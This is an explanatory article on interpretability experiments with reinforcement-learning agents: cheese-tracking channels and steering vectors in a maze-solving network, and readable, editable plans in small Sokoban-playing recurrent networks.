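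Grietzer and Turner then inspected all 128 channels while moving the cheese around, and picked out the eleven whose high values visibly moved with it. They used no numerical criterion. Visual inspection is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but a channel can follow the cheese without affecting what the network does, so the hypothesis needed a test.

### Swapping in activations from other mazes

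The test is called resampling. The researchers run the network on a maze A, but replace the values of the eleven channels with those the network computes on another maze B, then let the remaining layers run as usual. If the eleven channels matter only through the cheese's position, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ. If the cheese is elsewhere in maze B, the network should act as if the cheese in maze A had moved there.

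Mini and colleagues did this in 200 mazes and recorded how often the most probable action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The hypothesis predicts a first figure below 100 per cent, because the network may head for the corner regardless if the cheese is far from it in both mazes, and because sometimes both cheese positions lie in the same direction from the decision square. The 11 per cent is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, and the researchers concluded that the channels also affect behaviour weakly through something other than the cheese's position.

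A second test measured how much all the action probabilities changed, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. As a control, the researchers repeated the test on eleven channels picked at random from the others.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

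The cheese's position matters for the cheese-tracking channels and hardly at all for the others, as the hypothesis predicts. But if the eleven channels mattered only through the cheese's position, the 0.88 per cent figure should have been close to zero. It is about 70 per cent as large as the change with the cheese in a random place, and larger than either figure for the control channels.

The researchers acknowledged that these numbers were weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suspected that they had picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the actions, so any replacement would disturb the network more. A small comparison in Mini and colleagues' blog post supports this. Replacing channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18 per cent with the cheese in the same place and 0.31 per cent with it in a different place. For channel 52,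 which they chose at random, both figures were 0.06 per cent.

They also pointed out that an average over all squares can be the same whether many squares change slightly or a few change a lot. In a maze with 100 open squares, completely reversing the network's choice at one fork and changing nothing else would give an average of 1 per cent. A commenter suggested weighting each square by how often the agent would visit it. The procedure may also have diluted the effect. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers generated a new maze for each channel, so in the random condition the eleven channels could indicate eleven different places at once.

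The result at the decision square is more informative than these averages, because the cheese's position should matter most there. Together, the tests make it likely that the later layers use these channels mainly, but not only, for the cheese's position.

### Sending the agent to a chosen place

If the later layers use these channels to find the cheese, a false value somewhere else should attract the agent there. Mini and colleagues tested this by changing one activation out of 32,768. They set the value in channel 55 to +5.5 at the grid position corresponding to a chosen target, and the agent often went there instead of to the real cheese. The cheese normally produces values of about 0.6 in this channel, so the edit was roughly nine times as strong as a natural signal. The researchers had tuned its size by hand on one maze.

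To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from 100 mazes and made every open square the target in turn. If the direct path to the target has *t* steps with actions *a*₀ to *a*ₜ₋₁, their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network assigns to the right action at each step:

*P* = [π(*a*₀ | *s*₀) × π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × … × π(*a*ₜ₋₁ | *s*ₜ₋₁)]^(1/*t*)

This score makes short and long paths comparable. In 13×13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 when the researchers set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

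These are per-step probabilities, not success rates. A network that chose among the five actions at random would score 0.2. A network with a 0.647 chance of taking the right step each time would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only 1.3 per cent of the time, rising to 2.6 per cent with a 0.695 chance. It could still reach the end more often than that, because it can correct a wrong turn.

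Retargeting worked best for squares on or near the path from the starting square to the top-right corner. When the team measured it with a subset of seven channels, the score was about 0.9 for squares on that path, fell below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it and levelled off at around 0.2. The edits raised the score at every distance, but far from the path the unedited network's score was so low that the increase did not help much. Retargeting was also harder in larger mazes. In a comment under the blog post by Mini and colleagues, Turner guessed, without having run the statistics, that edits to about eleven activations would bring the agent to the top left of the largest mazes half the time and to the bottom right about 14 per cent of the time.

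The same edit works in one place and fails in another, even though the filters are the same everywhere. Another commenter noticed the same puzzle with the real cheese, which also attracts the agent more when it is near the top right. One possible reason is that the fully connected layer has separate weights for each position. Position can also matter earlier in the network, because the later convolutions have patches wide enough to include the edges of the picture. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up study of the same network, reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer can be read as directions to go up, right, down or left. When the cheese was in the training corner, these directions led to it. When it was elsewhere, they often led to the top right. Somewhere between the layer with the cheese-tracking channels and the last convolution,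 the network turns positions into directions, and this conversion favours the top right.

Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has further mechanisms for seeking cheese beyond the eleven channels. This is plausible, but some of the difference may arise because the edits imitated the signal crudely. Real cheese produces a pattern over several neighbouring activations in each channel, whereas the edits set a single activation to an unnaturally high value. In either case, the researchers controlled only part of what draws the agent to the cheese, and they said in the blog post that they did not yet understand in depth how the later layers use these channels.

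### A visible object in a known place

The maze network pursues cheese, a visible object in one place, and the network's architecture preserves the spatial layout of the picture. Anyone looking for the cheese in a channel therefore knows where to look before training begins, and can lay a picture of the channel over a picture of the maze and search by eye.

The same three facts made the experiments easy to design. The researchers could test whether a channel tracks the cheese by moving the cheese and changing nothing else. They only had to choose a position in the grid to specify a new target.

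Honesty and loyalty have no position, so researchers can't move them, as they can move the cheese, and see which activations change. Instead, they have to choose texts that they believe differ in honesty and hope that these don't also differ in tone, topic or length. Mini and colleagues could work out from their network's layout which activation to raise. Even if researchers find activations that track honesty in a language model, they won't be able to work out from its layout what to change to give the model a different value.

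A later experiment shows that the cheese's position is easy to find in a network of this kind. Oozeer and colleagues trained a simplified version of the design on the same maze game, with the rectifiers replaced by multiplications. They then trained a probe, a small model that reads a given piece of information from a network's activations, to detect cheese at one particular position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without cheese. On the output of the first convolution, the probe had an F1 score of 99.88 per cent, where 100 means no misses and no false alarms. The network has barely processed the picture at that stage, so the score shows little more than that the cheese is visible. Scores stayed near perfect along the main path through the convolutional layers. Oozeer and colleagues warn that probing gives only correlational evidence, so these scores don't establish whether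 the network uses the information.

### What the architecture left open

The architecture makes the cheese's position available to the later layers but does not force them to use it, so it only partly explains what Mini and colleagues found. The best evidence is that the two networks with the smallest training regions ignored cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares, even though they have the same architecture as the others.

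All 128 channels at the layer are equally able to carry the cheese's position, but replacing eleven control channels had about the same effect wherever the cheese was. The influence of the cheese's position is concentrated in some channels, and training determined which ones.

When one channel carried a false signal about the cheese's position, the agent still moved competently, and in many mazes it went to the false target. The network also didn't have to be this easy to redirect. As Mini and colleagues note, it could have used the cheese to work out where the top right was. A false signal in one channel would then have conflicted with the true signals in the others and might have made the agent worse at navigating mazes in general.

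Training also produced the redundancy, since one channel is enough to mark a position and the network has at least eleven that do. These channels do not all behave alike. Raising an activation in channel 88 had much the same effect as in channel 55, but in channel 42 the effect was confined to certain parts of the maze. Oozeer and colleagues found a similar spread in their network. When they broke the weights of their cheese probe into independent combinations of channels, the largest accounted for only 30 per cent of the variation, and it took 16 to reach 90 per cent.

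Training can also produce a different arrangement when an agent has more than one thing to find. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a smaller convolutional network that plays Heist, a maze game from the same collection. The agent has to collect up to three coloured keys in a fixed order and then a gem. Some channels in the first layer specialized in particular objects, but in later layers the researchers found no separate channels for the blue key, the green key and so on. The same channels responded to all of them, and their average activation differed depending on which object was the target.

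The part of this network that concerned places was again easy to read from the layout. Values were strongly negative in the regions the agent still had to visit, and rose towards zero as it collected each object. When the researchers set the values in three arms of a four-armed maze to zero, the agent always went to the fourth.

The choice between objects did not correspond to any location on the map. In a maze without locks, the agent took the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs. After the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one late layer, it took the green key first in 94 per cent. They had to try a range of values because they could not predict which object each value would lead to. The results come from one small network, mostly at a single point in its training, and many of the edits used values outside the normal range. Even so, they show that a convolutional network can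 represent its current target in a form that a search for dedicated channels would miss. The researchers noticed this representation by tracking average activations over whole runs of the game.

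## Whether the edits changed what the network wanted or what it saw

The cheese-tracking channels carry information about where the cheese is, and a false value in one of them can send the agent somewhere else. Similarly, someone who wants coffee and hears, wrongly, that the café has moved will walk to the wrong street but still want coffee just as much. Mini and colleagues claimed to have changed more than the network's information, writing that they had "algebraically modified the net's runtime goals". Most of the evidence on whether they did so comes from two steering vectors, one made from the cheese and one from the top-right corner.

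### Subtracting the cheese vector

The cheese vector *v* is the network's activations with cheese minus its activations without cheese, both taken when the agent is on its starting square. In the imaginary network with two activations, *v* was (1, 1). Suppose the agent then walks to a square where the activations, with cheese in view, would be (0, 0). Subtracting *v* makes them (−1, −1), and the remaining layers compute the move from those numbers.

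Hiding the cheese on that square might have produced (−1, −1) too, or it might have produced something else. To see when the two agree, let *E*(*a*) be the cheese's effect on the activations when the agent is on square *a*, so that *v* is *E*(*a*₀). In a maze *m* with cheese at position *x*, the activations after the subtraction are

Activ(*m*, *x*, *a*) − *E*(*a*₀) = Activ(*m*, no cheese, *a*) + [*E*(*a*) − *E*(*a*₀)]

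The term in brackets is the error, which is zero if the cheese has the same effect on the activations wherever the agent stands. The architecture guarantees this for part of the grid, because each activation at this layer depends on a patch of the picture at most 45 pixels wide. If the patch contains neither the agent nor its starting square, the subtraction gives that activation exactly the value it would have with the cheese hidden. The subtraction was therefore likely to resemble hiding the cheese to some extent. For activations whose patches contain both the agent and the cheese, only an experiment could show how good the match is.

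When Mini and colleagues subtracted the vector in 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The step towards the top right became much more probable, and the probabilities of the other actions hardly changed. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's moves incoherent, so the change was not just the effect of disturbing the network.

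The technique also worked in nearly all of the 14 other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with different cheese regions. Turner had put an 80 per cent probability on its visibly working in at least 7 of them. The network trained with cheese only in the corner never left its route to reach cheese, so there was nothing to subtract, and the one trained with a 2×2 region did so too rarely to give a clear result.

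### Signs that the edit hides the cheese

The team first thought the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese. Adding it should then have made the agent seek cheese more strongly, but it had almost no effect. Peli Grietzer then suggested that the vector changes whether the network detects cheese at one place. If so, subtracting it removes the signal that cheese is there, while adding it when the cheese is visible only repeats what the network has already detected.

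Grietzer's hypothesis also predicts that the vector will work in another maze only if the cheese is in the same place, and the team found roughly this. A vector from one maze had no effect in another where the cheese was elsewhere. It worked in a maze with different walls and colours when the cheese was on the same square, and vectors often worked when the cheese was up to two squares away in either direction. A vector that reduced the desire for cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was. The tolerance of two squares is unsurprising, because one step in a channel covers about one and a half maze squares and the cheese affects several neighbouring activations.

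Subtracting the vector led to the same moves as removing the cheese in some mazes, but not in a few others. Mini and colleagues concluded that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation of what the vector does. They showed individual mazes but didn't report how often the moves differed. In the network trained with a 14×14 cheese region, the edited agent weakly avoided the cheese in the maze that Turner displayed, which an inability to detect the cheese would not explain. Turner suggested that a smaller coefficient might work better there. Subtracting too much could plausibly produce a signal that the later layers treat as worse than no cheese.

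The resampling experiments support the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced the activations of the cheese-tracking channels with activations from a maze where the cheese was near the top right, the agent went there. When the activations came from a maze with cheese far from the top right, the agent usually ignored the false cheese and went to the top-right corner, as it often does when real cheese is that far away. The edit changed where the cheese seemed to be but not the network's preferences among places.

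### A vector for the top-right corner

A member of the team told Turner that if the technique were as general as he hoped, he should be able to find more than one vector in the maze setting. Turner agreed, and decided he would be much more pessimistic if he couldn't find another within a day. His attempts in January had failed. He gave his first new idea a 30 per cent chance of working, and it did.

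The idea came from an observation of Grietzer's. The agent is more inclined to go to the top right when the last square it can reach there is closer to the extreme corner. Turner therefore compared a maze *m* with a copy *m*′ that had an added corridor leading up to the corner:

*u* = Activ(*m*′, *x*, *a*₀) − Activ(*m*, *x*, *a*₀)

(The formula printed in the paper has the two mazes in the opposite order and leaves the cheese out of one of them. The paper's own caption gives the order used here, and Turner's post says that he did not alter the cheese.)

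Adding *u* made the agent more likely to take the path to the top right at the decision square, again over 100 mazes. In one maze, the agent normally settled well below the corner but reached it when *u* was added. Adding half of *u* had only a minor effect in that maze. Adding five or ten times *u* did little more than adding *u* once, and at twenty times the agent tended to go down or left from every square. The edit usually had less effect in smaller mazes. Subtracting *u* did not make the agent less likely to go to the top right. Adding *u* and subtracting *v* together produced both effects, which surprised the researchers, who had expected the edits to interfere with each other.

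Turner could not explain why the cheese vector worked only when subtracted and the top-right vector, *u*, only when added. Grietzer's hypothesis about the cheese suggests an answer. The mazes where Turner tested *u* lacked the extra corridor, so adding *u* would signal an opening that wasn't there, while subtracting it would have no such signal to remove. The cheese was present in its test mazes, so subtracting its vector made a difference and adding it did not. Nobody on the team tested this explanation for the corridor. A simple check would be to add a cheese vector in a maze without cheese, which should attract the agent to the missing cheese's position if the agent would normally go there.

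Mini and colleagues proposed instead that the network tracks how much priority to give to the top right, and that the vector raises this priority. One transfer result counts against this proposal. Turner took the vector from a 3×3 maze and added it in a much larger one, and the agent went competently to the middle. Small mazes occupy the middle of the picture, so the top right of the small maze is near the centre of the large one. A higher priority for the top right should have sent the agent to the large maze's own corner. But this is a single example, and vectors from a larger maze transferred better. With those vectors, the agent reached the corner in one maze, and in another it tended to go up and then right without quite getting there.

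In Turner's example of what he hoped for, we record someone's brain activity while they watch television, once with the smell of a donut and once without, and subtract the second recording from the first. If we then add the difference to their brain activity at work, they will want donuts. But the recordings differ in the smell as well as in any appetite it arouses, and someone who suddenly smelled donuts at work might also go looking for one. It is similarly unclear whether the maze vectors change what the network wants or what it sees.

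### A belief or part of a motive

A commenter on the first post by Mini and colleagues asked why they described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. The commenter pointed out that moving the cheese should change the agent's model of the maze rather than its motivation. Another reader had made a similar distinction before the results came out. This reader gave about a 12 per cent chance that someone could edit what the agent was trying to do without harming its general skill at mazes, not counting edits that only changed where the agent perceives the cheese.

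Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the computation that attracts the agent to a target, which follows the cheese whenever there is cheese. A channel that supplies the target is part of that computation, so changing the channel changes part of the motivation. Any motivation must eventually reduce to operations that are not motivations, and he expected this to feel strange to researchers the first few times they saw it.

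The commenter accepted the reduction, and it is hard to dispute. But it doesn't settle what role this part has. A thermostat is also made entirely of mechanical parts, and we can still distinguish its thermometer from its set point. Suppose the heater comes on when the reading *r* is below the set point *s*. If someone makes the thermometer read *b* degrees too high, the heater comes on when

*r* + *b* < *s*, which is the same as *r* < *s* − *b*

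The heater behaves exactly as if someone had lowered the set point by *b*. If the reading has no other use, watching the heater can't show whether someone changed the reading or the set point. Nearly the same is true of the maze network, because its only known use for the cheese's position is to go there. Turner's broad sense of motivation is reasonable for such a simple system, but it makes the claim to have edited a goal much weaker than it sounds.

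Grietzer instead thought that each of the several channels encoding the cheese's position starts a computation that makes the agent more likely to go to the cheese, each under slightly different conditions. The evidence was that a false value in channel 42 affected the agent only in some parts of the maze, while one in channel 55 had a wider effect. Ulisse Mini also applied integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each activation contributes to the output, and found signs that the later layers use the two channels differently.

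If Grietzer is right, the network's pursuit of cheese has several parts, as shard theory predicts. But he places that pursuit in the computations behind the gates, which the researchers did not edit. The channels also respond to cheese that the agent ignores, so their high values alone are not enough to be a motive to get it. A later experiment with the same network found this separation between detecting cheese and pursuing it across more of the network. In mazes with no inner walls, probes detected the cheese perfectly at most layers, but the cheese changed the agent's moves only when the agent was fairly near it. These mazes are very different from any in training, so the exact distances may not mean much.

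The commenter's larger concern was control over an agent's behaviour. Changing a belief redirects the maze agent because the step from "the cheese is there" to "go there" is short. In a capable agent that makes complicated plans, the commenter expected no reliable mapping from the state of its world model to a general kind of behaviour, such as petting all the cats in its environment. For example, to get a household robot to pet the cats by editing only its beliefs, someone would have to find false beliefs that make petting cats useful for whatever the robot already pursues. The robot may also notice evidence that contradicts them. The commenter thought some agents might have other parts that allow this kind of control, and would reserve the word "values" for those parts. A utility function is the classic example, though agents trained by reinforcement learning might not have one.

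Turner agreed that editing beliefs would not give this kind of control, and said he did not think redirecting an artificial general intelligence in this way was very practical. He was more interested in how training builds motivations, and in new methods of interpreting and steering models that the work might produce. The disagreement was therefore more about what to call the channel than about the prospects for control.

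### An experiment that could separate them

If a thermostat also displays its temperature reading, a faulty thermometer makes the display wrong, but a lower set point does not. A better experiment would similarly need the network to use the cheese's position for a second task, so that an edit to what the network saw would disrupt that task too, while an edit to what it wanted would not.

Researchers could train a network on mazes with a coloured border, rewarding it for reaching the cheese when the border is blue and for staying away from the cheese when it is red. They could then edit the activations and test the agent with both borders. An edit that moves the network's representation of the cheese's position should make the agent approach the false position under a blue border and avoid it under a red one. An edit to the motive should change whether the agent approaches or avoids the cheese,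 wherever the cheese is, and leave a probe for the cheese's position unaffected. The trained network might also have separate cheese channels for each border, in which case editing the blue-border channels would affect approach but not avoidance. Perception and motive would be hard to separate in that network, and Grietzer's description would fit it well.

Another reader of the post by Mini and colleagues proposed subtracting the cheese vector at each layer in turn, which needs no new training. In the input picture, the subtraction erases the cheese. The reader expected it to keep working while the network is mostly decoding the picture, and to stop working at the layer where the agent has begun to plan its moves. The experiment would be informative, but a failure would not necessarily show that planning had begun. The error term *E*(*a*) − *E*(*a*₀) grows whenever a layer combines the agent's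 position with the cheese's, and a layer could do that just to represent the distance between them.

### Channels that give a direction

The July 2023 follow-up study found the direction channels in the last convolutional layer by comparing the network's activations in two mazes drawn to differ by one wall. The agent had to go up to reach the cheese in one maze and right in the other. This comparison led to channel 121. Rotating the pair gave eight mazes in all, and the channel's values summed to more than 35 in the two where the path to the cheese led up, but to between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six. The high values appeared only around the agent's position, so this channel does not mark where the cheese is.

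When the cheese was in the training corner and the sum was above 30, the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. The author then collected 1,000 large mazes with the cheese elsewhere, in which the agent stood on the decision square and the sum was above 30. The agent still went up in about 95 per cent of them, but usually this was the way to the top right and not to the cheese. Channel 73 showed almost the same pattern for moves to the right. When its sum was high, the agent went right in 98 per cent of cases, whether or not the cheese was in the training corner. Right was the way to the cheese in 98 per cent of the mazes with cheese in the training corner and in only 33 per cent of the others. Some of this difference may arise because the decision squares were, on average, closer to the cheese and the corner in the mazes that resembled training.

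To test whether the channel causes the upward moves, the author set all of its values to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent starts at the bottom left, so it seldom needs to go up. The original network found the cheese in 40 per cent of the mazes and the edited network in 52 per cent.

| | Original network found the cheese | Original network did not |
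|---|---|---|
| Edited network found the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited network did not | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The published percentages add up to only 98%, so at least one of them is probably wrong. The gap between 15.7% and 3.5% is still far too large to be due to chance, since random variation between runs would produce about as many losses as gains.

The experiment supports only the conclusion that high values in channel 121 make the agent go up. It doesn't show that the edit removed part of the corner goal and strengthened the cheese goal, because the author chose mazes in which a push upwards usually does harm. With the cheese at the top left, the same edit might well have made the agent worse at finding it, and the author did not report that test.

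So channel 121 carries a direction signal for moving up. It is more than a fixed habit, because it depends on the walls, and changing a single wall can switch it off. By this layer the network has already worked out much of a route and at least partly determined where it leads. The signal isn't a goal, because going up may lead to the cheese, to the corner or to neither, and nothing in the channel determines which. It isn't a belief about the cheese either, since its values are often high when the cheese lies another way. Not every channel is as clear. For example, high values in another one seemed to mean "down or left". The information is also spread across channels. When the author set sixteen important channels to zero at once, the agent's moves in the example maze changed a lot, but it would still have gone to the cheese.

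The author hypothesizes that many such components each push for an action, some along the path to the cheese and some along the path to the top right, and that the last layers add up the pushes and follow the stronger total. This resembles a contest between shards, but it doesn't explain why some components respond to the path to the top right at all. The author suggested, in what they called a wild guess, that the network learned to go to the top right early in training, then gradually shifted towards the cheese until it succeeded in every training maze, and that training stopped with the older tendency still in place.

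## Small networks that plan ahead in Sokoban

In 2023, a commenter on the statistical post by Peli and Alex objected that competing pushes in different directions may determine where small networks go, while larger networks work differently. The commenter asked whether a larger network with a different architecture could learn an explicit path-finding algorithm such as A*, which explores routes systematically and returns the shortest. To the commenter, the maze network seemed too weak to support conclusions about how smarter agents make decisions. The commenter predicted that as agents improved, it would become simpler and more accurate to describe them as single-minded cheese-finders than as collections of shards. The commenter expected this to happen at or below human-level ability.

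Turner thought that training could not produce such an algorithm without large changes to the architecture, because search is awkward to represent in a deep convolutional network. He also denied that the network was weak. Langosco and colleagues had trained a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer, and it too learned to get the cheese every time in training. This is good evidence that the maze network had more capacity than its training mazes required. It is less useful as a reply to the commenter, who had asked what a more capable learner would do in new mazes.

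The commenter offered a bet or a small bounty on training DreamerV3 on the same mazes, but nobody in the thread reported running the experiment. The commenter gave the agent about a 20 per cent chance of getting the cheese in more than 99 per cent of test mazes. Turner said he would be "very surprised" by that result, but that neither outcome would much affect the case for shard theory in language models. He argued that the most capable language models relied on fairly plain reinforcement-learning algorithms and improved largely through more data and parameters. Another commenter suspected that the simplicity of the training task mattered more than the size of the network.

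Studies of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban help to separate these explanations, because they involve a smaller network and a harder task.

### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced an agent for such puzzles, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers of memory and runs all three layers three times before each move, with each run called a tick. The network therefore applies nine layers of computation per move, and it keeps its memory for the next move.

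A memory layer has 32 channels, each with one position for every square of the board. At each tick, it updates its memory *c* and its output *h*:

*c* ← *f* · *c* + *i* · *j*

*h* = *o* · tanh(*c*)

Here *f* controls how much of the old memory remains, *i* is the new content, *j* controls how much of that content enters the memory, and *o* controls the output. The layer computes all four by applying 3×3 filters to the encoded picture, the output of the layer below and its own previous output. At the next tick, the first layer also receives the last layer's output. Another connection feeds averages and maxima over the whole board back into each layer, so some information can cross the board at once.

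The training is model-free, meaning the agent gets no model of the game and no search procedure. Its reward is +10 for solving a level, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for every step.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters, just over a third as many as the maze network. About 0.8 million are in the layer that turns the final memory state into a move, which leaves fewer than half a million for working out the solution. After 2 billion training steps, the agent solved 99.3 per cent of new levels from the standard set and 76.6 per cent of levels from a harder, medium-difficulty set.

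### Reading a plan from the memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, slightly more than the maze network's 200 million. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

For every square, the researchers looked for information about whether the agent would step onto it later in the episode, and from which direction. They also looked for information about whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. They could fill in the correct answers only after the episode ended, because the answers depended on what the agent went on to do.

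For each square, the probe takes the list *g* of 32 memory values at the matching position in one layer. It gives each possible answer *k* (up, down, left, right or never) a score *w*ₖ · *g* and picks the answer with the highest score. Each *w*ₖ is a list of 32 learned weights, so the probe has 160 parameters. On the second memory layer, it identified future pushes in each direction with F1 scores of 91 to 93 per cent. A probe that received only the input for that square scored zero for three directions and 31 per cent for the fourth. This comparison matters because a future push, unlike the cheese in a maze, is not visible anywhere in the input.

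When the probes could also use the eight neighbouring squares, scores from the input rose to about 40 per cent, while scores from the memory improved only slightly. The network therefore stores most of what it represents about a square's future at that square's own position. Together, the predictions form a map of arrows, usually leading from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues also considered whether the network stores a list of its next moves. Much larger probes that could read a layer's entire memory predicted the action several steps ahead only a little better than probes on the input did, which is evidence against such a list.

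The map changes during the first moves of a level. Chains of arrows grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Sometimes a longer route replaces a chain that runs into an obstacle, or two boxes exchange targets. These changes are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they come from selected examples, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence that the plans exist.

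### What extra computation does

If the network builds its plan over many ticks, it should do better with more of them. Researchers can test this by showing it the first picture several times before it moves. They call these repeats thinking steps. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 episodes, and the plans they read from its memory became steadily more accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised their agent's success rate on medium levels by 4.7 per cent. On the levels it solved only with thinking steps, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it had none.

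In some levels the agent also gains time on its own by walking in a loop without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such loops, most of them starting within the first five steps. When a loop began, the plan in memory was less accurate than at the same point in other episodes, with an F1 score of 51 per cent against 68, but it then improved faster, by 0.96 points per step against 0.60. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops. Training probably reinforced the loops because they gave the network time before a push it could not undo.

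The maze network, which has no memory, could gain nothing from walking in a loop.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short solution and a long one. They then added the probe's vectors to the memory at chosen squares:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the required direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the edit had to make the agent walk the long way round and 200 in which it had to make the agent push a box the long way, and used random vectors of similar size as a control.

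| Layer edited | Long walk, probe vectors | Long walk, random vectors | Long push, probe vectors | Long push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits clearly work, although these levels made it easy for them, since a second good route was always available. On ordinary hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues needed a more precise method. For a probe vector *p*, they made the smallest change to the activations *h* that raised the probe's score to a chosen value α:

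*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, α − *p* · *h*) / |*p*|²

Editing the plan for a box produced the intended push in 49.3 per cent of cases. This rose to 82.5 per cent when researchers tried all three alternative directions and accepted any that worked without plainly ruining the level. Editing the agent's own planned steps succeeded in only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent of cases on the same two measures. The plan for the boxes seems to come first, with the agent's steps following from it.

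When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. Their edits therefore changed the agent's route, but it still headed for the same result, with every box on a target. In the maze network, a false value in one channel could send the agent to a different place. Redirecting an agent that keeps replanning would probably require editing whatever its plans start from, such as the activations that mark the targets. As with the cheese, it would then be hard to tell whether the edit had changed the agent's goal or only its information about the board.

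### How the filters extend a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the 2024 network's plan without a probe. Of its 96 channels, 59 are what they call path channels. A high value at a square in one of these means that a box or the agent will move off that square in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what these channels had carried over from earlier moves, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 path channels picked at random.

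Because single channels carry the plan, the researchers could look at the filters between them to see how the network builds it. Let *R*(*x*) be the value at column *x* in a channel for pushes to the right, and *D*(*x*) the value in a channel for pushes down. In simplified form, the filters do three things at each tick:

- *R*(*x* − 1) raises *R*(*x*), which extends a path forward from a box.
- *R*(*x* + 1) raises *R*(*x*), which extends a path backward from a target.
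- *R*(*x* − 1) raises *D*(*x*), which adds a turn.

For example, if the plan pushes a box right from column 2, the box will arrive in column 3, and the first filter supports another push right from there. These filters encode where each push leaves a box, which is part of a model of the game. The weights for turns are smaller, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

Walls produce negative values, and the same filters spread these back along the path. This weakens the dead end until another route can replace it, so the network in effect backtracks. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive in one level, the network extended its path straight through the wall. Where channels for different directions have high values at the same square, each lowers the others until only the strongest remains.

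The researchers used this account to help the network solve a much larger level. It had trained only on 10×10 boards, and very long paths faded before they were complete. When the researchers multiplied the weights of the extension filters by 1.4 and replaced the final layer with one that works on larger boards, the network solved a 40×40 level. They also found the same kinds of filters in four networks trained from other random seeds. The planning method seems to vary less between training runs than the line-seeking agents' colour preferences did.

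### Whether the network searches for an objective

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer with an internal planning process and a learned value function. It comes closer to being a mesa-optimizer than the maze network does, but it may not meet Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective.

Training penalized the agent 0.1 for every step, so shorter solutions earned more reward. Yet the values in the path channels don't fall as a path gets longer. The network prefers short routes because its chains grow only a few squares per tick, so the shorter route usually connects the box to the target first. This preference comes from the timing of the whole process, and no particular activation represents it. Someone searching the activations for parts of the agent's goal would easily find the targets but could miss the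 preference for short routes.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for a representation of how good each plan was and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. The later work weakens that conclusion by showing that, in one level, two complete routes are active at once until one suppresses the other. Whether this counts as search depends on whether competition between path segments is a way of evaluating them.

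### Size, memory and the task

The Sokoban results show that small size alone can't explain what the maze network lacks. A Sokoban network with about a third as many parameters as the maze network can represent moves dozens of steps ahead. Even a version with one memory layer, one tick per move and just under a million parameters had a readable plan, though a less accurate one.

Memory is a better candidate, but it can't be the whole explanation either. Both groups also trained convolutional networks without memory on Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues' network has 3.07 million parameters, close to the maze network's 3.5 million. A probe on all its layers predicted the future directions of boxes with an F1 score of 84.5 per cent. The plan improved from layer to layer but not from move to move, because the network had to compute it again from each new picture. The agent solved only 59.4 per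 cent of medium levels. In preliminary tests on a different memoryless network, Bush and colleagues found that editing the plan in its first layer steered the agent very reliably. Turner was probably too pessimistic about planning in deep convolutional networks, although no one has shown that any of these networks runs anything as orderly as A*.

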